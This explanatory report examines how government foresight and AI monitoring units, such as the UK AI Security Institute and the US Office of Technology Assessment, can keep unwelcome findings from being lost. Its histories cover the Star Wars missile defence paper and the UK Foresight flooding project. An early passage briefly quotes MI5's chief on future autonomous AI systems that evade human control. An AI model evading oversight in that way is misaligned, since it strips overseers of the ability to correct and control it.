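# Designing government AI foresight units that surface bad news

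## What government foresight units do and where bad news gets lost

Many governments keep small units that study what a new technology may soon make possible, who stands to gain and what could go wrong. They report to ministers, officials or members of parliament who have to make decisions about the technology now. The government usually pays for these reports and has often already put money or reputation behind the technology, so the unit must sometimes give its funder unwelcome findings. Some units have done this for years, while others have repeated the promises of a technology's backers. Courageous staff help, but much depends on things like whose budget funds the unit and who can hold back a report.

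### The terms

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Forecasting, by contrast, tries to identify the single most likely outcome. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, an introduction for UK civil servants, describes a typical exercise. Officials combine two uncertainties, whether the UK will lead or follow in innovation and whether nations will be open or closed to one another, to create four future worlds in which to test a policy. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study for the same office, explains that foresight starts from several futures and works back to the decision at hand, rather than extending the present as an ordinary plan does. The office also uses Foresight, capitalised, as the brand name for its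 long-running series of projects.

Horizon scanning, a foresight method, is the systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities, including those beyond the next election. For example, the House of Lords Library quotes an October 2025 speech by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service. He said MI5 needed to "scope out" possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that evade human control.

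Technology assessment is the study of the likely good and bad consequences of a technology, usually for a parliament or a government. A US congressional subcommittee first used the term in a report of October 1966, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). The subcommittee's examples of what needed assessing included toxic pesticides, radioactive waste, unemployment caused by machines, and computer data banks that invade privacy.

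A monitoring body, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a public body that tracks what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. A promotional vision is a picture of the future that serves to win money or support for a technology. AISI gives a mild example when it introduces its own work, putting AI's place in a government plan "to kickstart an era of economic growth" before the security risks. "Promotional" describes how people use the picture, which may still turn out to be accurate.

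An unwelcome signal, or bad news for short, is a finding that counts against a policy, industry or project that the unit's government supports. For example, while ministers are seeking investment from an AI company, a test might show that the company's new model lets amateurs break into hospital networks.

### Today's AI monitoring bodies

AISI is the best known of these units. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea came out of a meeting earlier that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models AISI now tests. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers and funds research, and it describes itself as part of the UK's science department. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards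 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office also enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

### Seven places where bad news gets lost

A finding has to pass through several hands before it can change a decision, and it can disappear at each of them:

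1. Nobody asks the unit to look for harm.
2. Those who hold the evidence withhold it.
3. Staff notice a problem and do not write it down.
4. Someone softens the text.
5. The report stays unpublished.
6. The report comes out and nobody answers it.
7. The host, meaning the institution that houses and funds the unit, closes it.

The later design sections follow this order: mandate, evidence, staff, the wording of warnings, publication and reply. The exception is protection against closure, which comes early, with the mandate, because it depends mostly on a unit's legal footing.

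A client can exclude bad news by the question it asks a foresight unit. In 1984 John Irvine and Ben Martin defined foresight as a search for the research areas and technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefit". *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013) quotes this definition and finds it too narrow to cover everything foresight does. A competent and honest unit working to it could still never report a danger, because the definition asks only for benefits. By contrast, the law that founded the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprinted in the office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, gave it the basic function of providing early indications of "probable beneficial and adverse impacts", so reporting harm was part of its job.

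Even with the right question, a unit needs access to AI models, and the most important ones belong to companies. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. UK law gave AISI little recourse. In 2024 the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models, but *AI safety*, a briefing for members of parliament, noted in October 2026 that the government had still not introduced them (Rough, 2026). AISI's testing therefore depends largely on the companies' agreement.

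The third loss is the hardest to document because it consists of memos that were never written. Outsiders can, however, observe whether staff have reason to be afraid. At CAISSI, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials would describe the center's situation to the Associated Press only anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. This doesn't prove that anyone at CAISSI has withheld a finding, but it does suggest what a tester there would consider before emailing an awkward result.

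Changing a single sentence can soften a warning, and so can removing terms from a whole vocabulary. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, in The Decoder, reports that the US government's AI action plan of July 2025 called for revisions to the AI risk framework of NIST, the national standards agency, including the removal of the terms "misinformation" and "climate change". Removing a term leaves testers with one fewer heading for reporting problems. But toning down a warning can sometimes make it more accurate. McCallum told his audience that he would choose his words carefully, given "the risk of hype and scaremongering", and that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The problem is pressure to change the wording from someone who has a stake in the conclusion and no new evidence. Critics of CAISSI fear such pressure now that its officials have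 been asked to report informally to a White House office, although others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

The clearest recent cases concern publication. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by WIRED, describes a finished US government study in which testers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The study was never published, and several people told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee recalled that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. The Trump administration's action plan then recommended the same kind of testing that the unpublished study had done. In June 2026 the administration reportedly went further and told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can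 do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the testing body was still not publishing its research.

Publishing a warning does not guarantee that governments will act on it. Foresight exercises in many countries had named pandemics as a key issue before COVID-19, but the School of International Futures found that governments had failed to act on the issue or keep their attention on it. Governments do sometimes respond promptly. In November 2026 the UK prime minister published a warning letter from AISI a day after receiving it, and announced his response in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Requests to a unit can also go without a reply. In a September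 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee complained that its request for a meeting with AISI, which it needed for an inquiry into AI and work, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Closing a foresight unit permanently stops it from reporting bad news. The US intelligence community had a small foresight team, the Strategic Futures Group, whose main product was the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, a public report issued every four years. In the preface to one edition, the team wrote that it did not "advocate policy positions or preferences". Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the team in 2025. The official explanation, in the *Fact Sheet* from her office (ODNI), is that the draft of the next edition broke professional standards of analysis and pushed an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security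 priorities". The first charge would be a fair reason to rewrite a report. The second is almost a definition of an unwelcome signal. Both could be true, but the fact sheet gives no example of a faulty inference, and readers without access to the draft cannot tell which charge led to the closure.

### Four older bodies and four questions

AI monitoring bodies are too young to show how such a unit fares over decades. Four other bodies have longer histories. One sat inside a legislature, one inside a national government, one inside the European Commission's research service, and one in a research centre that works partly for a parliament.

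| Body | Years | Host | Client | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), United States | 1972 to 1995 | US Congress | Committees of Congress | Give early indications of the good and bad effects of technology |
| Foresight programme, United Kingdom | 1994 to today | Government Office for Science and its predecessors | Ministers and departments | At first, find promising research areas and markets; later, study large questions that cut across departments |
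| Institute for Prospective Technological Studies, Seville | 1994 to 2016 under that name; work continues at the site | Joint Research Centre of the European Commission | Mainly the Commission's policy departments | Analyse technological change for EU policy |
| Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), Karlsruhe | 1995 to today | Karlsruhe's national research centre, since 2009 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Ministries, EU bodies and, through an office that ITAS runs, the German parliament | Study the consequences of technology and advise on them |

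The same four questions apply to each.

Bad news can first get lost when a foresight unit's questions are chosen, because a client that sets the unit's programme can steer it away from a subject without editing any report.

One test of a foresight unit is to compare what it wrote about the risks of a technology with what later happened. The test needs a technology that had powerful backers at the time, since any unit can criticise one that nobody is backing. Withheld evidence, findings that staff kept to themselves and softened wording all tend to show up as a gap between the report and the later facts.

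Formal rules only partly determine who can delay or stop a report. An official who cannot veto a report but can hold it until after a vote has much the same power as one who can veto it.

What happened to the report and to the unit? This question covers the last two points where bad news can get lost. If a unit's findings embarrassed its host and the unit still survived with its budget intact, that is good evidence for its design. Survival alone is weak evidence, because a unit can also survive by not offending its host.

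Comparing four bodies from different countries and decades can show that a given arrangement has worked or failed at least once, and how, but not which feature caused which result.

### Exaggerated danger and missed benefits are errors too

The founders of technology assessment, in the subcommittee of 1966, wanted an early warning system for both the good and the bad results of technology. *The Genie in the Bottle*, an article in *Resources* on the US law, made the economic case for including the good ones: a desirable technology may never appear if no single producer can collect enough of its benefits, so technology assessment can be "a throttle" as well as a brake. A foresight unit can therefore make four kinds of error. It can warn of a harm that never comes (a false alarm), fail to warn of one that does (a miss), promise a benefit that never arrives, or overlook a real one. Even a unit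 set up to surface bad news should not count every warning as a success, because a false alarm about a medicine that works can lead to deaths, just as a miss can.

Missed harms are harder to detect than false alarms, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a unit studies 100 technologies, 10 of which will do serious harm. It correctly warns about 8 of those 10 and wrongly warns about 8 of the 90 harmless ones, so half of its warnings are correct. Only 2 of the 84 technologies without a warning are dangerous, or 2.4 percent, so the absence of a warning is informative. Now suppose the unit's host suppresses three out of every four warnings, true and false alike. Of the 4 that remain, 2 are correct, so an evaluator who checks only the published warnings will notice no change in accuracy. But 96 technologies now have no warning, and 8 of them are dangerous. That is 8.3 percent,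 close to the 10 percent a reader would have assumed without the unit. An evaluator therefore has to look for missing warnings to judge whether a unit can be trusted.

Cassingena Harper found that evaluators very rarely did even the simpler check of whether foresight had been accurate. The exception was Japan, which had run national Delphi surveys for almost 40 years. In these surveys, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The forecasts turned out reasonably accurate, though this varied by sector.

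Warnings are harder to score than forecasts because people may act on them. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the harm, the warning looks afterwards like a false alarm. Telling them apart requires knowing who read the report and what they did next.

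## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small research agency that worked only for the US Congress. Before it existed, Congress got most of its expert advice on technology from the executive branch, often from the people who were asking for the money. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's complaint in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". In the House debate of 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher called Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The OTA was supposed to tell legislators things that a president's officials might prefer to leave out. Because it worked for Congress, it could embarrass a president without embarrassing its own host, which a unit inside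 a ministry cannot do.

### How Congress controlled the office

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (U.S. Congress, 1972) required the office to report harms as well as benefits and gave it a supervisory board of legislators. Six senators and six members of the House sat on the board, three from each party in each chamber. The director attended without a vote, and the chair alternated between the chambers. Democrats controlled the House from the office's opening until 1995, but they could not win a board vote without the support of at least one Republican.

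A committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could request a study. The senior minority member of a committee had to go through the chair, and an ordinary member of Congress had no right to a full study. In practice, OTA staff strongly influenced the choice of questions. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) described how staff suggested topics to committee aides, who sent them back as formal requests. Warner quoted a Senate aide who called this "lobbying". The practice is useful in a unit meant to find bad news because staff can propose a subject that no politician has thought of or wants to raise, although someone with the power to request a study still has to agree.

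The board also had to approve every full report before release, and approval usually took about two weeks. The Act allowed the board to withhold a report on security grounds or under the exemptions in the freedom of information law.

A full study took about 18 months on average, according to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020), a paper on how Congress might rebuild the office. At its peak, the office had a budget of $22 million and about 140 permanent staff, who hired outside experts to write large parts of the studies. For each study, the staff convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from industry, labour, consumer groups and science, which typically met three times. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might then comment on a draft. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, so the critics had no veto. But the team had to list the major criticisms,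 with its replies, in a memo that went to the director and then to the board, which made those criticisms hard to hide.

OTA's reports set out options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. A committee that disliked an option could ignore it without rejecting the report. Staff could still reach blunt conclusions about the technology itself, as they did on missile defence.

### The missile defence paper

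In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon named the programme the Strategic Defense Initiative, but it was widely known as Star Wars. The office expected Congress to ask about the programme and hired Ashton Carter to study it. Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had previously worked for the office, later became President Obama's defense secretary. Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, then asked for the results in time for hearings in April 1984.

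Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that would attack Soviet missiles in their boost phase, the few minutes when their engines burn. A missile is an attractive target then because it is hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads, perhaps ten of them. Later the defence has to find the separate warheads among many decoys. But the boost phase happens over Soviet territory, so the weapons or their mirrors and sensors have to be in space, and satellites in low orbit spend most of their time over other parts of the Earth.

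Carter sketched an example defence against 1,400 Soviet missiles launched together. At a range of 2,000 kilometres, a powerful chemical laser has to hold its beam on each missile for five seconds, so it can destroy 30 missiles in the roughly 150 seconds available. Keeping five lasers over the missile fields at all times takes 160 in orbit, and those five can stop only 150 of the 1,400 missiles. For the rest, Carter added 900 satellites with X-ray lasers, which are powered by a nuclear explosion and which nobody had yet built to the required standard. He also included 28,000 interceptor rockets for warheads in mid-flight and 140,000 for warheads close to their targets. Covering the whole country would have taken twice as many of the latter.

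The Soviet Union could also change its missiles. Studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile of similar size could burn out in less than a minute if it carried 25 percent less payload. By Carter's figures, each chemical laser would then have about 30 seconds instead of 150 and could destroy 6 missiles instead of 30. A heat shield and a steady spin could make a missile nine times as hard to burn through. The Soviet Union could instead shoot first at the satellites, which follow predictable orbits, and would need to destroy only enough of them to open a hole in the defense. Carter noted that a laser would probably be good at hitting satellites well before it was good enough to hit a rising missile.

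The paper's central economic idea is the cost exchange ratio, which compares what the attacker pays to add weapons with what the defender pays to cancel them out. Carter explained why the ratio gets much worse for the defender when the goal is to protect cities. Suppose ten warheads are coming at ten missile silos, one for each, and the defender wants to save a single silo. One interceptor is enough, because the defender can choose which silo to protect at the last moment. If the targets are ten cities and the defender wants to save all of them, each city needs ten interceptors, 100 in all, because the attacker can send all ten warheads to any one city. If the attacker doubles the number of warheads, the defender has to buy one more interceptor in the silo case and another 100 in the city case.

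Carter defined a "near-perfect" defence as one that let through no more than 100 megatons of explosive power, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. This was generous, since 5 megatons over the ten largest US cities could kill several million people. Even by that standard, Carter judged the prospect of success "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". Besides the countermeasures and the cost, Carter pointed out that the Soviet Union could re-aim its missiles at cities alone, and could deliver bombs by aircraft, cruise missile or ship.

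The paper made narrower claims than its reputation suggests. Carter wrote that nobody could prove a perfect defence impossible. The paper called the case for a partial defence controversial and listed six goals that such a defence might serve. Carter thought older kinds of ground-based interceptor might be enough for modest goals.

### The attack on the paper and the office's answer

Warner gave the critics' case in full and grouped it under security, "sloppy management" and technical error. The security complaint was that Carter had seen secret weapons designs and that the office had published the paper without formal clearance. An Army official who read the draft warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but the staff apparently did not contact them. A scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote that the paper revealed ideas that had never appeared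 in open literature. Carter had argued in the paper that the physics was well known and the schemes were too vague for secret details to matter. Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate, and Senator Orrin Hatch, who sat on the office's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to do so. The FBI replied that it needed a request from the board or an executive agency. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to make one because it would have had to identify the secret passages in public.

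The complaint about management was partly right. The paper was a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking. John Gibbons, the director, then read long passages of it to the Senate committee, and newspapers and politicians treated it as the office's official verdict. Warner also found the office's choice of people lopsided. Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. A workshop on arms control in space had, by Warner's count, one clear supporter of missile defence among 25 participants. The office would have been wiser to include more supporters, if only to hear their objections before publication.

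The technical complaint is harder to judge from Warner's account, which cites three hostile reviews but describes no error that any of them alleged. One real dispute was over Carter's assumption that, for some systems, the number of satellites must rise in proportion to the number of missiles. Critics at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory argued that it could rise roughly as the square root, so that twice as many missiles would require about 41 percent more satellites. That would improve the cost exchange for the defender, but it would do nothing about fast-burning missiles or attacks on the satellites, and Carter's conclusion rested at least as much on those.

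In June 1984 William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, formally asked the office to withdraw the paper. Gibbons sent it, along with the Pentagon's criticisms, to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief who later became defense secretary. All three commended the paper and advised against withdrawal, and it stayed in print. Warner called the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence. Townes had called a perfect defence "quite impractical" the year before, but he was also a frequent adviser to Reagan's defense secretary. A better objection is that Carter thanked Kent in the acknowledgements for help with the research.

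Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, had warned the director, Gibbons, that he might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by entering such partisan fights. Warner proposed that the board approve every publication and that advisory panels be able to veto reports they considered biased. The veto would have let a few panel members suppress a finding. Warner's more useful suggestion was to print the criticised agency's comments as an appendix, so that readers could compare them with the report.

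### What happened to the technology

The office published a full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, in September 1985, with a companion report on anti-satellite weapons. The assessment gave far more room than Carter's paper to the arguments for a partial defence, but it reached much the same main conclusion, that the United States could not assure the survival of its population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. A third study, in 1988, concluded that there was a significant probability that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, since nobody could test it under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's security review delayed the public version of that study, which appeared without its chapters on Soviet countermeasures. The Pentagon had failed to get Carter's paper withdrawn, but its control of classified information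 still allowed it to delay and shorten a report. In the same year Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

The United States never built the shield. The government gave up on the X-ray laser in 1992, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed the Strategic Defense Initiative as an organisation, after about $30 billion of spending. In 2010 a laser on a modified Boeing 747 destroyed a ballistic missile in its boost phase, but the Pentagon cancelled the project within two years because the aircraft would have had to fly too close to enemy territory. The country now relies on a few dozen ground-based interceptors intended for a small attack from a state such as North Korea, which is close to what Carter thought feasible. The debate resumed in 2025, when President Trump ordered a new national shield with interceptors in space.

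This record supports Carter, but it is an imperfect test because the Soviet Union collapsed before either side had to spend money on defeating the other's system. Some of Reagan's supporters also credit the programme with pushing Moscow towards arms control, which historians still debate. Carter had listed influence on arms control among the possible uses of a partial defence.

The paper also contains something close to a false alarm. Carter wrote that it was "clear that potent directed-energy weapons will be developed" for other military purposes, such as attacking satellites and aircraft, and that arms control would have to deal with them. Thirty years later the US Navy was testing a single laser of modest power against drones and small boats. Carter gave no date, but a reader in 1984 would surely have expected such weapons much sooner.

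### Other reports

One accurate report could be luck, but the office's unwelcome findings on polygraphs, or lie detectors, also held up. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find leakers among government employees. The office reviewed the research for a House committee that autumn. It found some evidence that the test worked in criminal investigations of a specific incident, but very little that it worked for screening employees in general. Twenty years later the National Research Council reviewed the evidence for the Energy Department and reached a similar conclusion. In its example, a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of 10 spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

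The office published its main report on automation and work, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, in April 1984, when many people feared that robots would soon replace most factory workers. The staff concluded that programmable machines were unlikely to cause large national unemployment in the near term, but could worsen unemployment in particular regions, especially the industrial states around the Great Lakes. The national forecast was right for the 1980s, as US manufacturing employed about 18 million people in both 1984 and 1989. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later found that industrial robots reduced jobs and wages between 1990 and 2007 in the areas most exposed to them, many of which were in the Great Lakes region.

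Someone who used the report to plan a career would still not have foreseen the biggest event, the fall in manufacturing employment from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. Economists disagree about how much of the fall came from automation and how much from Chinese imports, and the report was not meant to look that far ahead. But readers can easily mistake a reassuring finding about the next few years for one about the next thirty.

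The office's doubts about synthetic fuels may have saved a great deal of money. Congress had created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to subsidise the production of oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale. Graves and Schuman report that Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican member of the office's board, told the Senate in 1995 that the office's cautions about the corporation had helped to save $60 billion. Grassley was defending the office at the time, and the fall in oil prices in the 1980s would have hurt the corporation in any case. If prices had kept rising, the same caution might have looked like a failure to see the benefits of synthetic fuels.

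Grassley's list also includes a finding that favoured a technology. The office's studies showed that Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, would save money by paying for pneumonia vaccines and for smear tests for cervical cancer, and Congress changed the law so that Medicare covered both.

A unit can also fail by reporting a danger too late. The Congressional Research Service recorded this complaint from both supporters and critics of the office. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said reports too often came out well after Congress had made its decision. Staff tried to make up for this with briefings, testimony and shorter papers, including Carter's. These faster formats had fewer safeguards than the full reports and caused the most trouble.

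### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut spending and to reduce committee staff by a third. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies before making deeper cuts elsewhere. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told a House committee in April 1995 that the office did "good work and useful work", and argued that closing it would give Republicans the moral authority to cut other agencies.

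Officially, the office was closed because other congressional agencies already had science staff who could do the same work, as Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, argued. Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, called the office "a luxury". Its defenders also came from both parties. Sternberg, in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides*, reported a bipartisan House vote to save it by moving a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service. The Librarian of Congress, who ran that service, opposed the plan, as did the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress ended the office's funding in November 1995 but did not repeal the Act of 1972.

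Graves and Schuman weigh three explanations for the closure: the symbolic value of the cut, resentment over missile defence and a belief that the staff leaned left. They consider the first by far the most important, and the dates support them. The office survived Carter's paper on missile defence by eleven years, and its budget grew from about $15 million in 1984 to about $22 million. Stevens, who in 1984 had predicted its destruction, defended it in 1995. The savings themselves cannot have been the motive, because the office took less than 1 percent of the legislative branch's budget.

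The Republicans who had just come to power needed a symbolic sacrifice, and conservative resentment of the office probably made it easier to choose. Conservatives had distrusted it from the start, when many saw it as Senator Edward Kennedy's private think tank, and the missile defence dispute gave them a specific grievance. Gibbons left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser, which is unlikely to have reassured Republicans about the staff's politics. Reppert's *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move* linked his departure to a difficult period of reorganisation and tight budgets.

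### Did neutrality protect the office?

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, is the best-known account of the office's behaviour. Bimber argued that the office was neutral because it had to be in order to survive, whereas most people assume that experts are neutral by training until politicians corrupt them. An adviser to a president gains by being loyal to one person, but the office served many committees in both chambers, and members of both parties voted on its budget. Siding with one faction would have made enemies of others who could hurt it, so it avoided recommendations, balanced its panels and looked for friends on both sides.

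Erica Goldman recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and Congress had cut the budget, while a newspaper columnist accused Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing panels, and Gibbons, who arrived in 1979, deliberately stayed out of party fights. By 1988 the office had largely overcome the old suspicions, according to Reppert's *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (1988).

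Critics on the left doubted that such neutrality was possible. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, argued that the office's style hid the value judgments that go into choosing and framing any study. In the missile defence paper, whether a laser could destroy 30 missiles or 6 was a question of fact, but Carter's choice to test the programme first against Reagan's most ambitious words, rather than a modest goal, was a judgment. He did explain that choice openly.

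A more practical reply to Bimber is that neutrality won the office respect but no supporters who depended on it. Goldman thinks it closed for "lack of demand", because too few members of Congress used it. Graves and Schuman likewise describe its constituency as limited to committees, which were also losing staff and power in 1995. Balanced reports gave each side something but rarely a victory, so nobody had a strong reason to fight for more of them.

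But neutrality alone can't explain the closure. The Congressional Research Service is also neutral, and it survived 1995 with about 13 percent fewer staff. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, survived with about 20 percent fewer. The research service answers questions from any member on any subject, so every new member soon has a reason to value it. The Office of Technology Assessment worked mainly for committee chairs, and many members who voted in 1995 had never received anything from it. Bimber's argument explains how the office survived while power in Congress was spread among many committees, but in 1995 power moved to the Speaker and neutrality was no longer enough to protect it.

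### The partial successor and the attempts at revival

Congress's auditor, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, took over part of the OTA's work. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 of GAO's budget for a trial technology assessment, and in November 2002 GAO published the resulting report on fingerprint scanners and similar devices for border control. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 analysts and plans to expand to 140. The team has since covered AI, including in a 2025 assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI.

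GAO is harder to abolish than OTA was. It is far larger, its head serves a single 15-year term, and it can point to the money its audits save. Its technology work is less secure, because Congress set it up through instructions attached to annual spending bills and, as of 2020, had not passed a law establishing it. Graves and Schuman also worried about GAO's bureaucracy and culture. They proposed leaving most assessments of federal programmes to GAO and creating a small separate office to look further ahead.

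Congress could reopen the office without passing a new law to authorize it, because the Act of 1972 is still in force. It would have to provide money and appoint a new board and advisory council. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act left it out.

The latest attempt is a bill of 29 October 2026, which would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, lead it, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). One of the Democrats, Sean Casten, asked how many revolutionary technologies Congress had failed to fund in favour of "less useful dead ends". The new office would answer urgent questions through a fast track and carry out long studies, the Federation of American Scientists explained in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of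 Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. That would address the old complaint about slowness, and perhaps the lack of demand as well. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

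## The UK Foresight programme

The UK's Foresight programme sits inside the government it advises. Unlike the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, it has no law of its own and no bipartisan board, so a government can change its purpose without asking Parliament. The government did so in 2002, and one of the studies that followed, on flooding, is among the clearest cases of a government unit's warning helping to change a budget.

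### A search for opportunities

The UK government set out its aims in the 1993 White Paper *Realising our potential*. William Waldegrave, the minister who published it, told the House of Commons that scientists should work more closely with the users of their research and so "contribute more effectively to wealth creation" and to the quality of life (Hansard, 1993). The Royal Society described Foresight as a tool for that purpose.

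In 1994 the Office of Science and Technology, then responsible for government research policy, set up 15 panels, each for a sector such as chemicals, food and drink, or financial services. The panels had to consider which trends would shape the next 10 to 20 years, which research would best address them, how to spend public research money, and whether regulation or skills needed attention. *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review for members of parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, lists these questions.

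Nobody asked the panels what damage a technology might do. They could raise dangers under the heading of trends but were not required to, whereas the American law of 1972 required a search for harm. The panels' lists also influenced who could win funding. The government created a £40 million fund for joint university-company projects on Foresight's priorities, which could pay for only 24 of more than 500 applications in the first round. Panel members who described their own field as risky or disappointing would have hurt their colleagues' chances.

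The Foresight programme looked only for opportunities, but its priority lists could still miss them. The panels made 360 recommendations in 1995, and the parliamentary reviewers found that absence from the lists appeared to be a "fatal handicap" for a field seeking support. They gave the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. They warned that tying funds to the original lists would fix the agenda as experts had seen it in 1994 or earlier.

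The parliamentary reviewers praised Foresight for bringing academics and companies together, but thought the publicly funded research councils would probably have moved towards its priorities anyway. They also worried that government departments were not responding enough. The Office of Science and Technology examined departments' relationship with Foresight in its *Report on the Whitehall audit of the Foresight programme* (1997). The reviewers suggested that the next round look beyond wealth to social needs and sustainability.

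That round, which also used panels, soon lost momentum, and David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, replaced it in 2002. King had advised ministers during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in British livestock. In a speech printed in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *fst journal* (2003), he argued that foresight might have predicted the scale of the epidemic, because farmers were moving far more animals around the country than in the previous large outbreak, in 1967.

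Under King, a staff of 25 ran no more than four projects at a time, each lasting 12 to 18 months. Every project had a "stakeholder" department, often with a minister closely involved, and the staff handed the finished report to that department for action. Two of the first four projects, on cognitive systems and the electromagnetic spectrum, still looked mainly for commercial opportunities. A third weighed the risks and rewards of new information technology for crime and trust, and the fourth was about floods.

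### The Future Flooding project

King asked how the risks of flooding and coastal erosion in the UK might change over the next 100 years, and what the government and private companies could do about them. About 60 experts worked on the answer for 18 months, at a cost of roughly £1 million. They published it in April 2004, with a summary in the Office of Science and Technology's *Future Flooding*.

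The team defined risk as probability multiplied by consequences. Suppose a house has a 1 in 75 chance of flooding each year and a flood would do £30,000 of damage. The average loss is £400 a year. If climate change doubles the chance of a flood, and the owners grow richer and buy more valuable things so that a flood does twice the damage, the average loss rises to £1,600. Estimating national flood risk therefore requires projections of both the economy and the climate.

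The team used four scenarios, which differed in whether power stayed with national and local bodies or moved to international ones, and in whether people valued private consumption or community more. The team paired each scenario with a level of greenhouse gas emissions. "World Markets", for example, combined fast growth and consumerism with high emissions, while "Local Stewardship" combined slower growth and community values with medium-low emissions.

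Panels of scientists then judged how much each of 19 causes, such as rising seas or building on flood plains, would multiply flood risk in each scenario. The team fed these judgments into a computer model that the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, had helped to develop. The model combined them with national databases to estimate losses and draw maps. The first run estimated what would happen if spending and policy stayed as they were. Later runs added defences, planning rules and other responses.

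In 2004, floods caused about £1.4 billion of damage a year, and the country spent about £800 million a year on preventing them. With no change in policy, the team estimated that by the 2080s the yearly damage would rise by less than £1 billion under the Local Stewardship scenario and by about £27 billion under World Markets. The number of people at high risk from rivers and the sea would grow from 1.6 million to between 2.3 and 3.6 million. Measured against national income, the worst case was National Enterprise, which had fairly high emissions and poor growth, because the country would have less money to pay for the damage.

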